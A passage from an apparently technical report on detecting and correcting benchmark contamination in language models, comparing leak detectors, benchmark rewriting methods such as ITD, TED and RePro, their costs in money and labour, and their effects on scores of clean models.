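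Shihab and colleagues made some of their estimates of detector efficacy by training Pythia-160m, a very small model, on items from the reading benchmark SQuAD. Each leaked item appeared four times in the training data.

| What leaked | Efficacy of the best detector | Items needed if 10% leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 0.741 | about 1,100 |
| Question with its words shuffled | 0.343 | about 5,300 |
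| Answer only | 0.150 | about 27,000 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. A second experiment compared each contaminated model with a clean copy that was otherwise trained the same way, and found no measurable effect from the leaked answers. If the efficacy is zero, no number of items would be enough.

They also prove a limit that applies to every possible test of the same model outputs. It depends on $\rho$, the separability of leaked and clean items, which is never smaller than the efficacy of any one detector. (Its square is the chi-square divergence between the model's outputs on leaked items and on clean ones.) For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the power is at most

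$$0.05 + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{(1 + p^2\rho^2)^m - 1}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3 and 5% of GSM8K leaked, no test has more than a 34% chance of detecting the leak. A better detector could get closer to this limit, but exceeding it would require different evidence, such as the training data itself.

The formula for the number of items is unreliable when that number is small. Shihab and colleagues tested it in nine settings that passed their validity checks, where it prescribed between 14 and 72 items. The chance of detecting the leak should have been 80% but was between 1% and 74%. In a typical setting, the evaluator needed about 1.7 times as many items as the formula prescribed. This is probably because the bell-curve approximation is poor for so few items, but Shihab and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

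The example requires 275 items, which is more than were checked, and that number should be treated as a minimum. It applies only if the evaluator already knows the average score of clean items. An evaluator who has to estimate that average from an equally large clean sample needs about 550 items in each sample. Outsiders auditing a closed model generally don't have a clean sample.

### Which items leaked?

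Detector-gated rewriting requires deciding whether each item leaked, which is much harder than deciding whether the benchmark as a whole did. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarising earlier research, describes individual membership in the training data as "close to undetectable" and pooling a weak signal over a whole dataset as much easier.

If half of a benchmark leaked, the detector with an efficacy of 0.3 would need only a few hundred items to establish that some of them had. But used on single items with a false alarm rate of 10%, it would miss about 84% of the leaked ones, again assuming bell curves of equal width. Testing more items strengthens the evidence about the benchmark as a whole, but doesn't make it easier to tell whether any one item leaked. An evaluator could therefore know that a benchmark had leaked and still have little idea which items to rewrite.

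When few items have leaked, false alarms are a problem even for a good detector. If 100 of 1,000 items leaked, a detector that misses 14% of leaked items and flags 10% of clean ones would flag 86 leaked items and 90 clean ones, so more than half of the rewriting would be unnecessary. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) checked 61 combinations of detection method and dataset, including some for image classifiers. When 10% of the examples were in the training data, only 16 of the combinations were right about at least 95% of the examples they flagged.

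### What the misses do to a filtered score

The damage also depends on what the evaluator does with the flagged items. If they drop them, the earlier formula by Chai and colleagues gives the expected score on the rest, and it takes only counting to derive. Of $N$ items, $pN$ leaked and $(1-p)N$ are clean. The detector passes a share $1-t$ of the leaked items and a share $1-f$ of the clean ones. That leaves $p(1-t)N$ leaked items, on which the model scores $A+g$, and $(1-p)(1-f)N$ clean items, on which it scores $A$. The score on what remains is the weighted average

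$$S = \frac{(1-p)(1-f)\,A + p(1-t)\,(A+g)}{(1-p)(1-f) + p(1-t)}.$$

When Chai and colleagues ran Min-K% on a model they had trained on MMLU items, it missed about 14% of the leaked items at a false alarm rate of 10%. Suppose the model scores 50% on clean items and 90% on leaked ones, and half of the benchmark leaked. Removing the flagged items leaves clean items equal to 45% of the original benchmark and leaked items equal to 7%, so the filtered score is (0.45 × 50% + 0.07 × 90%) / 0.52, or about 55%. If 80% of the benchmark leaked, the filtered score is about 65%, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

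The last column below uses a miss rate of 81% instead, the rough estimate for the Loss detector after reinforcement learning.

| Leaked share | No filter | Filter that misses 14% | Filter that misses 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 53.6% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 55.4% | 68.9% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 65.3% | 81.3% |

The better filter nearly restores the clean score of 50% when the leak is small, but it leaves the score 15 points too high when most of the benchmark leaked. Dropping flagged items shrinks the benchmark, so the leaked items that the filter missed make up a larger share of it. In the worst case for this filter, only 29% of the items remain, and more than a third of those are leaked. The weaker filter barely changes the score.

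Rewriting the flagged items instead of dropping them avoids this concentration of missed items, because the total number of items stays the same. With the better detector and 80% of the benchmark leaked, the missed items would add 4.5 points to the score instead of 15. This assumes perfect rewriting, which Zhu and colleagues did not achieve.

The formula also assumes that missed leaked items are as inflated as flagged ones, and that the remaining clean items are as hard as those dropped. The GSM8K results from the planted leak suggest that the first assumption is wrong, since Llama-2 had gained little from most of the problems that MinKProb missed. If detectors mostly miss items that the model has barely memorized, the formula overstates the remaining inflation, and the case for rewriting everything is weaker than the miss rate suggests. Reasoning models may be different, since Wang and colleagues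 found that much of the inflation survived while the signs of memorization faded.

The clean items could bias the score in the other direction. If false alarms mostly affect familiar or predictable questions, and these are also easier, the clean items that remain will be harder than average. Chai and colleagues warn of this selection bias, especially at high false alarm rates, but do not estimate its size.

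### What an imperfect detector can still do

Zhu and colleagues kept a detector even though it misses some leaked items. One reason is that rewriting every item cannot distinguish mild contamination from contamination so heavy that even the new wording is familiar to the model. A detector may be able to distinguish them, since it should flag far more items for a heavily contaminated model.

Anand's results show that this can work. To exclude predictable endings, Anand counted a problem only if models from other families could not complete it as well. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled 11.4% of MATH-500 and a smaller Qwen2.5 model recalled 5.8%, while the five models from other families recalled between 0.6% and 1.6%. These percentages single out the Qwen2.5 models, but they don't measure the share of problems that leaked.

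Zarzecki and colleagues likewise found CoDeC more useful for comparing models on the same dataset than for judging one model alone. A flaw in the dataset should affect all the models similarly, so an outlier is still informative. Google's Gemma 3 models had consistently lower CoDeC scores than the other families, and were the only models that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag for the GSM8K training problems. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably did not train them on those problems.

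If the evaluator knows the detector's error rates, they can also estimate how much of the benchmark leaked. Shihab and colleagues point to a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the detector flags a share $q$ of all items, then

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}.$$

If a detector with $t$ = 80% and $f$ = 30% flags half of a benchmark, the implied leaked share is 40%, although the result does not show which items leaked. The estimate is sensitive to errors in the rates. If the false alarm rate were really 40%, the same result would imply a leaked share of 25%. For the treat-all strategy, $q$, $t$ and $f$ are all 1, so the formula gives zero over zero.

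A high flag rate is much better evidence of leakage than a low one is of its absence. Angulo and colleagues call detection "a floor" because it can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. In Anand's test, the DeepSeek model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a flag rate as low as those of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B could recite half of the benchmark. An evaluator who saw only the low rate would have no reason to suspect this.

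## What does it cost in computing, money and labour?

An evaluator who rewrites every item doesn't have to worry about leaked items that a detector would miss, and the rewriting is cheap. At 2026 prices, three rewrites of each GSM8K problem cost about $18 with a mid-priced language model. Paying people to read the rewrites costs far more. Zhu and colleagues gave expense as one reason for keeping a detector, but they were paying GPT-4's 2024 prices, which were about ten times as high.

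### What the 300% counts

Zhu and colleagues put the extra overhead of "All" at about 300%, but they don't define overhead or say what they are comparing it with. If the comparison is with the MinKProb run, "All" would have needed four times as many rewrites, which is impossible for MMLU given their flag rates. MinKProb flagged 79.4% of the 850 leaked items, or 675, and 180 items still exceeded the threshold at the end. Those 180 must have gone through all three rewrites, and the other 495 through at least one, so the run used between 1,035 and 2,025 rewrites. "All" used three for each of the 850 items, or 2,550, which is at most 146% more.

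An ordinary evaluation, which asks the model each question once, is a more plausible baseline. Compared with that, three rewrites per item add three calls for every original call, an increase of 300%. Counting calls treats a call to GPT-4 and a call to a small model on the evaluator's own hardware as equal, so it is a poor guide to the cost in money.

### The price of the calls

Let $N$ be the number of items, $w$ the number of rewrites per item and $c$ the price of one rewrite. Let $h$ be the cost of checking an item's final version, $M$ the number of models under test, and $u$ the price of one answer from a model. On top of an ordinary evaluation, the treat-all strategy costs

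$$N(wc + h) + MNu.$$

The evaluator pays the first part once and the second part for every model. With a detector that flags a share $q$ of the items, the evaluator rewrites, checks and retests only those, but also pays a set-up cost $T$ for each model. If flagged items need $w'$ rewrites on average and the models share no rewrites, the cost is

$$M\,[\,T + qN(w'c + h + u)\,].$$

For GSM8K, "All" takes 3 × 1,319 = 3,957 rewriting calls. For Phi-3-mini, the detector flagged 696 problems, and about 197 still exceeded the threshold at the end. By the same reasoning as for MMLU, that run took between 1,090 and 2,090 calls. The Mistral-7B run, with one flagged problem, took between one and three calls.

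Zhu and colleagues' GSM8K prompt contains instructions and two worked examples. With the problem and its solution, it is roughly 1,000 tokens long, and the reply is perhaps 250. For MMLU, reasonable guesses are 500 tokens for the prompt and 150 for the reply. The table applies these numbers to the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* from November 2026, the prices OpenAI listed in September, and the price listed in OpenAI's *GPT-4* for the 2023 model that Zhu and colleagues used.

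| Rewriting model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | GSM8K, "All" | GSM8K, detector on Phi-3-mini | Full MMLU, "All" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30 / $60 | $178 | $49–94 | $1,011 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $89 | $25–47 | $527 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $71 | $20–38 | $421 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $18 | $5–9 | $105 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.89 | $0.25–0.47 | $5 |

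The first row helps explain why Zhu and colleagues cut MMLU from 14,042 items to 850. By this estimate, the full benchmark would have cost about $1,000, compared with about $60 for the sample. Today, the same cut would save an evaluator around $100 with a mid-priced model.

These estimates could be too low for a model that reasons before it replies, since developers charge for the reasoning as output. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each rewrite, the GSM8K bill would rise from $71 to about $390. Anthropic charges half price for batches of requests that can wait, but each rewrite starts from the previous one, so the evaluator would have to send three batches one after another.

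Under "All", the first two versions of each problem are used only to produce the third. Zhu and colleagues found that a single rewrite removed a good part of the inflation, so an evaluator could reasonably stop after one. That would take 1,319 calls, which is within the range for the detector run on Phi-3-mini. The treat-all strategy needs many calls partly because it uses the three-rewrite limit from a procedure designed around a detector.

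The additional test run can cost more than the rewriting. Running GSM8K on Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $63 if the model reads and writes 1,000 tokens per problem. A harder benchmark of the same size would cost more than $1,000 to run if the model wrote 20,000 tokens per answer.

### Reading the rewrites

Some rewrites are faulty, like the butterfly version of the chicken problem, and someone has to find them. If a person earning $50 an hour needs two minutes to compare the final version of a problem with the original, checking all 1,319 takes 44 hours and costs about $2,200, over a hundred times the price of the calls. Checking only the 696 problems flagged for Phi-3-mini takes 23 hours, so the detector would save about $1,000 in labour and only $8 to $13 in calls. Two minutes is a guess, but checking would cost more than the calls even at two seconds per problem.

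A script can do part of the checking. Opoku and Banahene had a language model write two new versions of each sampled item, then automatically compared the numbers, answer and length with the original. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they also checked that the answer options were intact and that the wording had changed enough. Twelve rewrites had changed too little and had to be redone. But the butterfly problem has the same quantities and answer as the original, so a script that compares only those would pass it.

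Opoku and Banahene did not read all 1,500 versions. They ranked the items by how likely they were to be defective, read the most suspicious ones, and describe the set as "mechanically checked and partly read, not verified". They have also prepared a larger audit, with 800 GSM8K problems and 900 new ones for comparison. Its versions are written, but under the audit's rules no model may be tested until Opoku and Banahene have both read a random sample.

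### What the detector costs

An evaluator needs token probabilities to run MinKProb, and not every developer's interface returns them. The evaluator also needs a threshold. Zhu and colleagues set theirs by training each model on rewritten test items, so an evaluator using their method has to rewrite some items before the detector can flag any.

The computing required is modest. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a few hundred short problems takes minutes on one data-centre GPU. Scoring every original and every rewrite with MinKProb then takes between 2,400 and 3,400 passes for Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, but in each pass the model only processes the question, without generating any text.

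Access is the harder problem, because outsiders can set a threshold this way only for models they can train. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users. An evaluator might borrow a threshold from an open model, but the thresholds Zhu and colleagues found differed widely between models. The treat-all strategy needs neither token probabilities nor a threshold, so evaluators of closed models often have to choose between rewriting every item and using a different kind of detector.

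### One set of rewrites for many models

Zhu and colleagues cached GPT-4's rewrites and reused them for every model. The released cache has over 4,000 entries for GSM8K and more than 2,500 for MMLU, or about three per item. If an evaluator tests ten models on one cached set of GSM8K rewrites, the $18 for rewriting and the $2,200 for reading come to about $220 per model.

Without a cache, detector runs like the one on Phi-3-mini would together use more rewrites than "All" after two to four models. With a cache they would never use more, but they would save fewer rewrites as the number of models grows. If 52.8% of the problems were flagged independently for each of five models, 98% of the problems would need a rewrite for at least one model. In practice the flags probably overlap more, since some problems circulate more widely than others.

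A shared set also gives every model the same test. With the detector, Phi-3-mini answered 696 rewritten problems and 623 originals, while Mistral answered one rewritten problem and 1,318 originals. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this difference as a source of bias. Under "All", both models answer identical questions, so any badly worded problems are at least the same for both.

Publishing the cache lets others repeat the evaluation, but it also puts the rewrites on the web, where they can enter training data as the originals did. A model trained on them would score well on the rewritten test, and the evaluator would conclude that its original score needed little correction. Opoku and Banahene therefore kept their new versions private until they had finished scoring. This doesn't fully protect the questions when the model is closed, because the evaluator has to send them to its developer.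 An evaluator can also generate a new set for each round of testing. The calls are cheap enough, but someone has to read each new set, and its scores are not strictly comparable with those from the previous set.

### Rewriting a random sample

If the evaluator only wants to know how far a model's average score should fall, they don't need to rewrite the whole benchmark. They can draw $n$ items at random and test the model on both versions of each. For each item, they subtract the average result on the rewritten versions from the result on the original, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean of these differences estimates the correction. If $s$ is their standard deviation, the 95% margin of error is

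$$1.96 \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}.$$

The last factor falls to zero when the sample includes every item, since nothing is then left to chance in the choice of items.

Opoku and Banahene did this with 200 GSM8K problems and five models. The margins ranged from 3.5 points for a version of Phi-3-mini to 5.8 for SmolLM2-1.7B. Rewriting each of the 200 problems three times would take 600 calls and less than seven hours of reading, about 15% of the work for the full benchmark.

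With a margin of 3.5 points, the sample would probably have been enough to show that the 6.8-point fall for Phi-3-mini under "All" was real, but it could not have shown whether the 2.0-point fall for Mistral was. Opoku and Banahene's simulated audits of 200 problems detected a planted difference of 10 points 95% of the time, one of 5 points 56% of the time and one of 2 points only 22% of the time. By the formula above, a margin of 2 points would require about 470 to 790 problems, depending on the model. The evaluator would then have to rewrite a third to a half of the benchmark, or more, and the saving would be more modest.

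Subtracting the estimated correction from the model's score on the full original benchmark is better than reporting its score on the rewritten sample. For Phi-3-mini, the sample score would have a margin of about 5 points, compared with 3.5 for the correction. The correction is the difference between two scores, so some of the luck in drawing easy or hard problems cancels out.

Sampling works less well for strong models. When Opoku and Banahene let Phi-3-mini write longer answers, it scored 87.5%, and only 22 of the 200 problems showed any difference between versions. They do not trust the formula when fewer than 30 problems differ or the sample has fewer than 200 items. In those cases they use a bound that holds whatever the data look like,

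$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/0.05)}{n}},$$

which for 200 items is 19.2 points. That is useless for a correction of a few points, so for a model near the top of the scale it may be simpler to rewrite everything. No sample size helps with the part of a leak's benefit that carries over to new wording.

The 850 MMLU items that Zhu and colleagues tested were also a sample, with equal numbers from each subject category. The categories differ in size, so an evaluator who wants the correction for the whole benchmark should weight each category's result by that category's share of the 14,042 items. Zhu and colleagues report a single unweighted accuracy.

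### Many answers instead of new questions

TED samples many answers to each question instead of changing the questions. In *Generalization or Memorization*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observe that a model reciting from memory gives nearly the same text each time. Even if each token has a probability of 95%, two sampled answers will share the same 100 tokens less than 1% of the time, so frequent repetition suggests memorisation.

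The TED data contain 51 answers for each item. One is the "greedy" answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token, and the other 50 involve some randomness. The greedy answer is the most likely to be memorised text, so TED discards every answer within two token changes of it. It then removes duplicates and scores the rest. In one test, a model that had seen the leaked items 20 times scored 93.0%, and TED reduced this to 30.8%. Before the leak, the model scored 21.9%, and TED lowered that score by only one point.

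Chai and colleagues got much less consistent results with TED on leaked MMLU items. TED lowered Llama 3 8B's score by less than 6 points, leaving it far above the clean copy's, but lowered Mistral's to 22.4%, about half the clean copy's score. One possible reason is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short, so a correct answer may look like the greedy one whether or not the model memorised it.

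TED requires no token probabilities, rewriting or reading, but it requires 50 more answers per item than an ordinary run, for every model. At $63 per run of GSM8K, that adds about $3,200 for Claude Fable 5.2. The treat-all strategy, which involves rewriting every problem, reading the rewrites and running the test once more, adds about $2,300. For ten such models, TED would cost about $32,000 and the treat-all strategy less than $3,000, because the models share the rewrites. TED costs less for a cheap model such as Claude Haiku 5.5, whose additional answers would cost about $40, much less than reading the rewrites. Dong and colleagues suggest sampling in parallel, which saves time but not computing, and they note that TED works better with more samples.

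DeconIEP needs no repeated answers, but the evaluator first has to train its generator. Chai and colleagues, who developed the method, used 400 benchmark items for this. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

### Compared with a new benchmark

Writing new questions is much more expensive than rewriting old ones. Rewriting and reading a GSM8K problem costs about $1.70 on the assumptions above. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of over $120,000 for the 448 expert-written science questions in GPQA, or about $270 per question. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, allocated $500,000, and nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed to the exam, according to *EternalMath* (2026).

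That comparison understates the cost of rewriting, because anyone who can do school arithmetic can check a GSM8K problem, but only an expert can check a rewritten GPQA question. If an expert took 15 minutes per question at $100 an hour, checking all 448 would cost about $11,000, which is still less than a tenth of what the originals cost.

The cost gap between new and rewritten questions may be narrowing in mathematics. *EternalMath* describes a benchmark that language models build from recently published theorems. Code verifies the answers, so people only have to audit the results. Where code can do the checking, new questions may eventually cost little more than rewritten ones, and evaluators would have less reason to reuse a leaked benchmark.

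## What does it do to scores on items that never leaked?

If a model never saw an item, its result on that item isn't inflated, so any change after rewriting is an error the evaluator introduced. The treat-all strategy exposes every clean item to this risk, while a detector with a 30% false alarm rate exposes 30% of them. In most tests, the average score of a clean model moves by only a few points. But ITD-style rewriting of MMLU also changes whether a clean model answers correctly on about one item in six, and the average loss differs from model to model.

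The form effect, $d$, is the number of points a model loses on an item it has never seen because of the new wording alone. It is positive if the rewrite is harder than the original and negative if the rewrite is easier. A faulty rewrite counts as harder because the evaluator may mark sound reasoning as wrong.

### What GPT-4 did to the questions

GPT-4's first version of the chicken problem dropped the word "each", and the second version that Zhu and colleagues published is no better. Julia "bakes 3 chew sticks each day for her 20 parrots", which eat 15 sticks in the morning and 25 around midday, and the question is how many she must bake for the last session. As written, she bakes only 3 sticks a day, but the parrots have already eaten 40. GPT-4's solution instead assumes three sticks per parrot, so a model that reads the question literally cannot reach the reference answer.

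Rewriting an MMLU item can make it harder without introducing an outright mistake. One item asks which strategy is "most likely to encourage Kerry to be more cooperative with classmates". The third version asks what approach an educator could "utilize" given Kerry's "lately antagonistic behavior", and it changes memorising rules to absorbing "constructive behavioral norms", although GPT-4 had instructions to avoid uncommon words. It also drops "most likely", so more than one option could be defensible.

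The worked examples in those instructions also have faults. One is meant to show GPT-4 how to rewrite a problem about babysitting pay, with an answer of 10, but the rewrite is an unrelated problem about selling honey, with an answer of 18. The MMLU example asks when the Renaissance took place, and the best of the original options is "The Late Middle Ages". The rewrite changes this option to the era "just before the Renaissance", which cannot be right, and changes another from classical antiquity to the period of transition from the Middle Ages, which describes the Renaissance fairly well.

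### Did the quality checks rule out a form effect?

Zhu and colleagues gave both versions to the untrained Llama-2-7B to test whether the difficulty had changed. Its score rose from 12.6% to 13.3% on GSM8K and fell from 45.7% to 44.0% on the MMLU sample. They concluded that the difficulty was unchanged within the margin of error.

By Wang's rule of thumb, that margin is about 3.4 points on 850 MMLU items, so the true loss could be as large as 5 points. The rewrites also came from the MinKProb run, which had left many items unchanged.

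Llama-2 also solved only 12.6% of the GSM8K problems, so faulty rewrites could not lower its score much. If 10% of the rewrites, chosen at random, had no correct answer, Llama-2 would lose only about 1.3 points, too few for this test to detect. Phi-3-mini, which scored 79.8%, would lose about 8 points. Testing a weak model therefore provides little evidence of how rewriting affects a strong one.

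Zhu and colleagues also compared rewrites with originals by hand. They judged that at most 11.76% of the MMLU rewrites and 8.03% of the GSM8K ones had simpler or more common phrasing, without any real change in difficulty. In 3.9% of the GSM8K samples, the answer had changed at some step, but GPT-4 had supplied a correct new one. The reviewers assessed difficulty by checking whether the description had become simpler and whether it contained extra information. These checks would not have caught the parrot problem, where information is missing.

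*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison of several rewriting methods, reported less favourable results for ITD. Its rewrites had a correct reference answer for 89% of GSM8K problems and 81% of the competition problems in MATH. On MATH, the rate fell from around 90% at the two easiest levels to between 75% and 80% at the two hardest. People who saw only the original, the rewrite and the reference answer then judged 600 of the ITD rewrites and agreed with the automatic verdict every time.

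These error rates may not apply to the rewrites that Zhu and colleagues used. If 11% of those had carried wrong answers, these errors alone should have lowered Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score by about 9 points and Mistral's by about 4.5, but under "All" the scores fell by only 6.8 and 2.0. Either GPT-4 made fewer errors in 2024, or models often give the intended answer even when the question is faulty. The 11% figure is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues separately report that 81% of rewrites were correct among the 88% of GSM8K problems that their own method could rewrite. Even if every other rewrite had been correct, the overall rate would be 83%, not the 89% that an 11% error rate implies, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of rewrites.

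### Equal averages can hide different answers

A comparison of average scores can miss much of what rewriting does. Sun and colleagues therefore compare results item by item, recording 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For item $i$ of $n$, let $x_i$ be an uncontaminated model's result on the original and $y_i$ its result on the rewrite. Let $z_i$ be the result on the rewrite after the model has trained on the originals. Their two measures are

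$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i \neq y_i], \qquad \text{Resistance} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i \neq z_i].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two results differ and 0 when they match. Fidelity is thus the share of items on which rewriting leaves a clean model's result unchanged. Resistance, short for contamination resistance, is the share of rewritten items on which training on the originals makes no difference. Five items are enough to show why the average is not sufficient:

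| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, originals | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Clean model, rewrites | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 40% |
| Contaminated model, rewrites | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | 60% |

The clean model scores 40% before and after the rewriting, but only item 3 has the same result both times, so fidelity is 20%. The leak changes only the result on item 1, so resistance is 80%.

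A good method needs both fidelity and resistance. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives a fidelity of 100%, but the leak keeps its full effect. Replacing GSM8K with a history quiz might give excellent resistance, but the results would no longer measure arithmetic.

### Ten models, five benchmarks and twenty ways to update them

Sun and colleagues started with 14 models and kept ten in which three detectors found no sign of contamination. The ten had 3 to 34 billion parameters. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and RepliQA, a recent set of questions about invented people and places that no model could have seen.

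They leaked the benchmark to the model in two ways. For the mild leak, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 general instruction examples and trained the model on the mixture for one pass. For the intensive leak, they trained it on the benchmark alone for three passes, as a developer who wanted to cheat might.

GPT-4o updated the benchmarks in 20 ways. Sixteen were meant to preserve the meaning and ranged from adding typos to translating the items into Chinese. The other four produced new questions on the same topic. This study's version of ITD adds a relevant scenario to the question, changes its sentence structure, swaps in synonyms and paraphrases any answer options. It differs somewhat from what Zhu and colleagues did, but it rewrites every item without using a detector, so it tests the treat-all strategy. The table gives averages over the ten models.

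| Benchmark | Fidelity of ITD | Resistance, mild leak: unmodified | Resistance, mild leak: ITD | Resistance, intensive leak: unmodified | Resistance, intensive leak: ITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 84.6% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| MMLU | 83.6% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 87.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.1% | 79.4% | 82.9% | 68.7% | 74.2% |
| GSM8K | 81.1% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
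| RepliQA | 96.3% | 70.9% | 80.1% | 59.7% | 72.7% |

The mild leak changed the results on 11.8% of the original MMLU items and 10.1% of the rewritten ones. Rewriting therefore improved resistance by 1.7 points, but it also changed a clean model's result on 16.4% of items. The tradeoff is better on RepliQA, but the high fidelity there is misleading because clean models cannot know invented facts and get nearly every question wrong in either wording.

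None of the 20 methods did well on both measures. Typos and synonyms kept fidelity above 90% on most benchmarks but barely improved resistance. MPA, a heavier method that also adds and reorders answer options, lowered fidelity on MMLU to 68.6%. The four methods that produce new questions were tested only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where they reached 89% to 98% resistance but only 65% to 77% fidelity. No method that preserves meaning improved resistance significantly on every benchmark compared with leaving the items unchanged.

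Some of the lost fidelity comes from faulty questions. When MPA expanded the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?", GPT-4o set it in the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

But low fidelity does not prove that a question is faulty. Reordering the answer options on MMLU gave a fidelity of 81.4%, slightly below that of ITD, although the order does not affect the question's meaning. Putting an irrelevant web link in front of each GSM8K problem changed 11.5% of the results. A model's results on individual items are unstable, and any change to the text would alter some of them. The detectors may also have missed contamination in some models, in which case the loss of memorised answers would explain some of the changes.

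### Why the average loss can be close to zero

Chai and colleagues found that ITD barely changed average scores on clean data. They contaminated each model with items from either MMLU or TruthfulQA, then applied ITD to the other benchmark. The average changed by at most 0.2 points for Mistral and Qwen2.5, and by 1.0 and 1.6 points for Llama 3. Overwriting "shortcut neurons" changed it by 5.7 to 25.6 points.

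ITD may have done so little harm to Mistral because the detector seems to have flagged few or no TruthfulQA items. An evaluator who treats every item as leaked would not have this protection.

Gains and losses can also cancel. Let $a$ be the share of clean items that go from right to wrong after rewriting, and $b$ the share that go from wrong to right. Then

$$d = a - b, \qquad \text{Fidelity} = 1 - (a + b).$$

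If rewriting changes the model's answers from right to wrong on 8.2% of MMLU items and from wrong to right on another 8.2%, the average score does not move, but fidelity, the share of items with the same result before and after, is 83.6%. The near-zero losses in one study and the low fidelity in the other could therefore both be true of the same rewrites.

Chai and colleagues also estimated the form effect more directly by testing the clean copies on both the original wording and paraphrases.

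| Clean copy | MMLU, original | MMLU, paraphrased | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 45.1% | 43.4% | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3 | 57.6% | 56.5% | 47.4% | 46.7% |

Five of the six scores are 0.7 to 3.8 points lower on the paraphrases. This suggests that ordinary paraphrasing has a small positive form effect, though some of the difference could be chance. Three successive rewrites could lower scores more.

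If an evaluator only wants an average, changes that cancel are harmless apart from the noise they add. On $n$ clean items, the 95% margin of error for the change in score is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a+b}{n}}.$$

The GSM8K fidelity that Sun and colleagues found gives an $a+b$ of 18.9% and a margin of 2.3 points on 1,319 problems. If Mistral was as unstable as the ten models in that study, rewriting could by chance have caused its entire 2.0-point fall under "All".

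Gains and losses from rewording are also less likely to cancel out as models improve. A model that answers 95% of the original items correctly can gain from easier wording only on the 5% it missed, but it can lose marks on any of the other 95%. Rewriting every item on a benchmark that strong models have nearly solved will therefore tend to lower scores even for models that never saw the items.

### Some models do better on the new wording

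When a score rises after rewriting, the cause must be the change in wording or chance, because losing memorised answers cannot raise a score. Recent studies have found many such rises.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on several paraphrases of each question from four benchmarks. They discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original, then used a language model and a separate classifier to check that the rest had the same meaning. Each model answered without random sampling, so differences between its answers came from the wording.

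On TruthfulQA, the average over all wordings was 2.9 points higher than the original score for Qwen-3 4B and 3.9 points lower for Qwen-3 32B. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1 8B gained 3.2 points and Qwen-3 1.7B lost 7.3. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on GSM8K. Memorisation may explain some of the GSM8K drop, since the benchmark has been public since 2021, but the paraphrases may also have contributed. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of the pairs they judged, depending on the benchmark. If 5% of the paraphrases had changed the meaning, that alone could lower a score of 94% by almost 5 points.

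Most of the average scores moved by 5 points or less, but on some combinations of model and benchmark, up to 23% of questions changed between correct, incorrect and not attempted. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's most common answer across a problem's wordings was correct more often than its answer to the original, by 1.5 points, and the two answers differed on 12.7% of problems.

An evaluator with several versions of each item could reduce the form effect by scoring the model's most common answer across them. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original GSM8K wording and averaged 89.7% across all wordings, but its most common answer was correct 93.6% of the time. The three versions from ITD are less suitable for this because they can all contain the same mistake, as they did with the chickens. Taking the most common of several answers can also raise a score by itself, so the evaluator would have to treat the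 original questions the same way, for example by sampling several answers to each.

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove faulty questions altogether. Their method, RePro, uses a language model to rewrite a mathematics problem with new numbers, conditions or settings. It then translates the new problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and discards the problem if an automated prover can't prove the answer. RePro kept 88% of the GSM8K problems and 59% of the MATH problems, but only 34% at the hardest level of MATH.

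Some scores still fell when the answers were correct. Of the 13 models that Zhou and colleagues tested on MATH, some improved, but Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest level, and Llama-3.2-3B lost points at every level, up to 15.1.

Zhou and colleagues looked for causes other than memorisation by calculating each problem's average drop in score across the models and correlating it with features of the rewrite. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

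| Feature of the rewrite | Correlation with the fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change in the length of the problem | 0.00 |
| Difference in wording from the original | −0.03 |
| Change in the size of the numbers | 0.01 |
| Change in the length of the solution | 0.10 |
| Length of the Lean proof | 0.14 |
| Length of the new solution | 0.17 |

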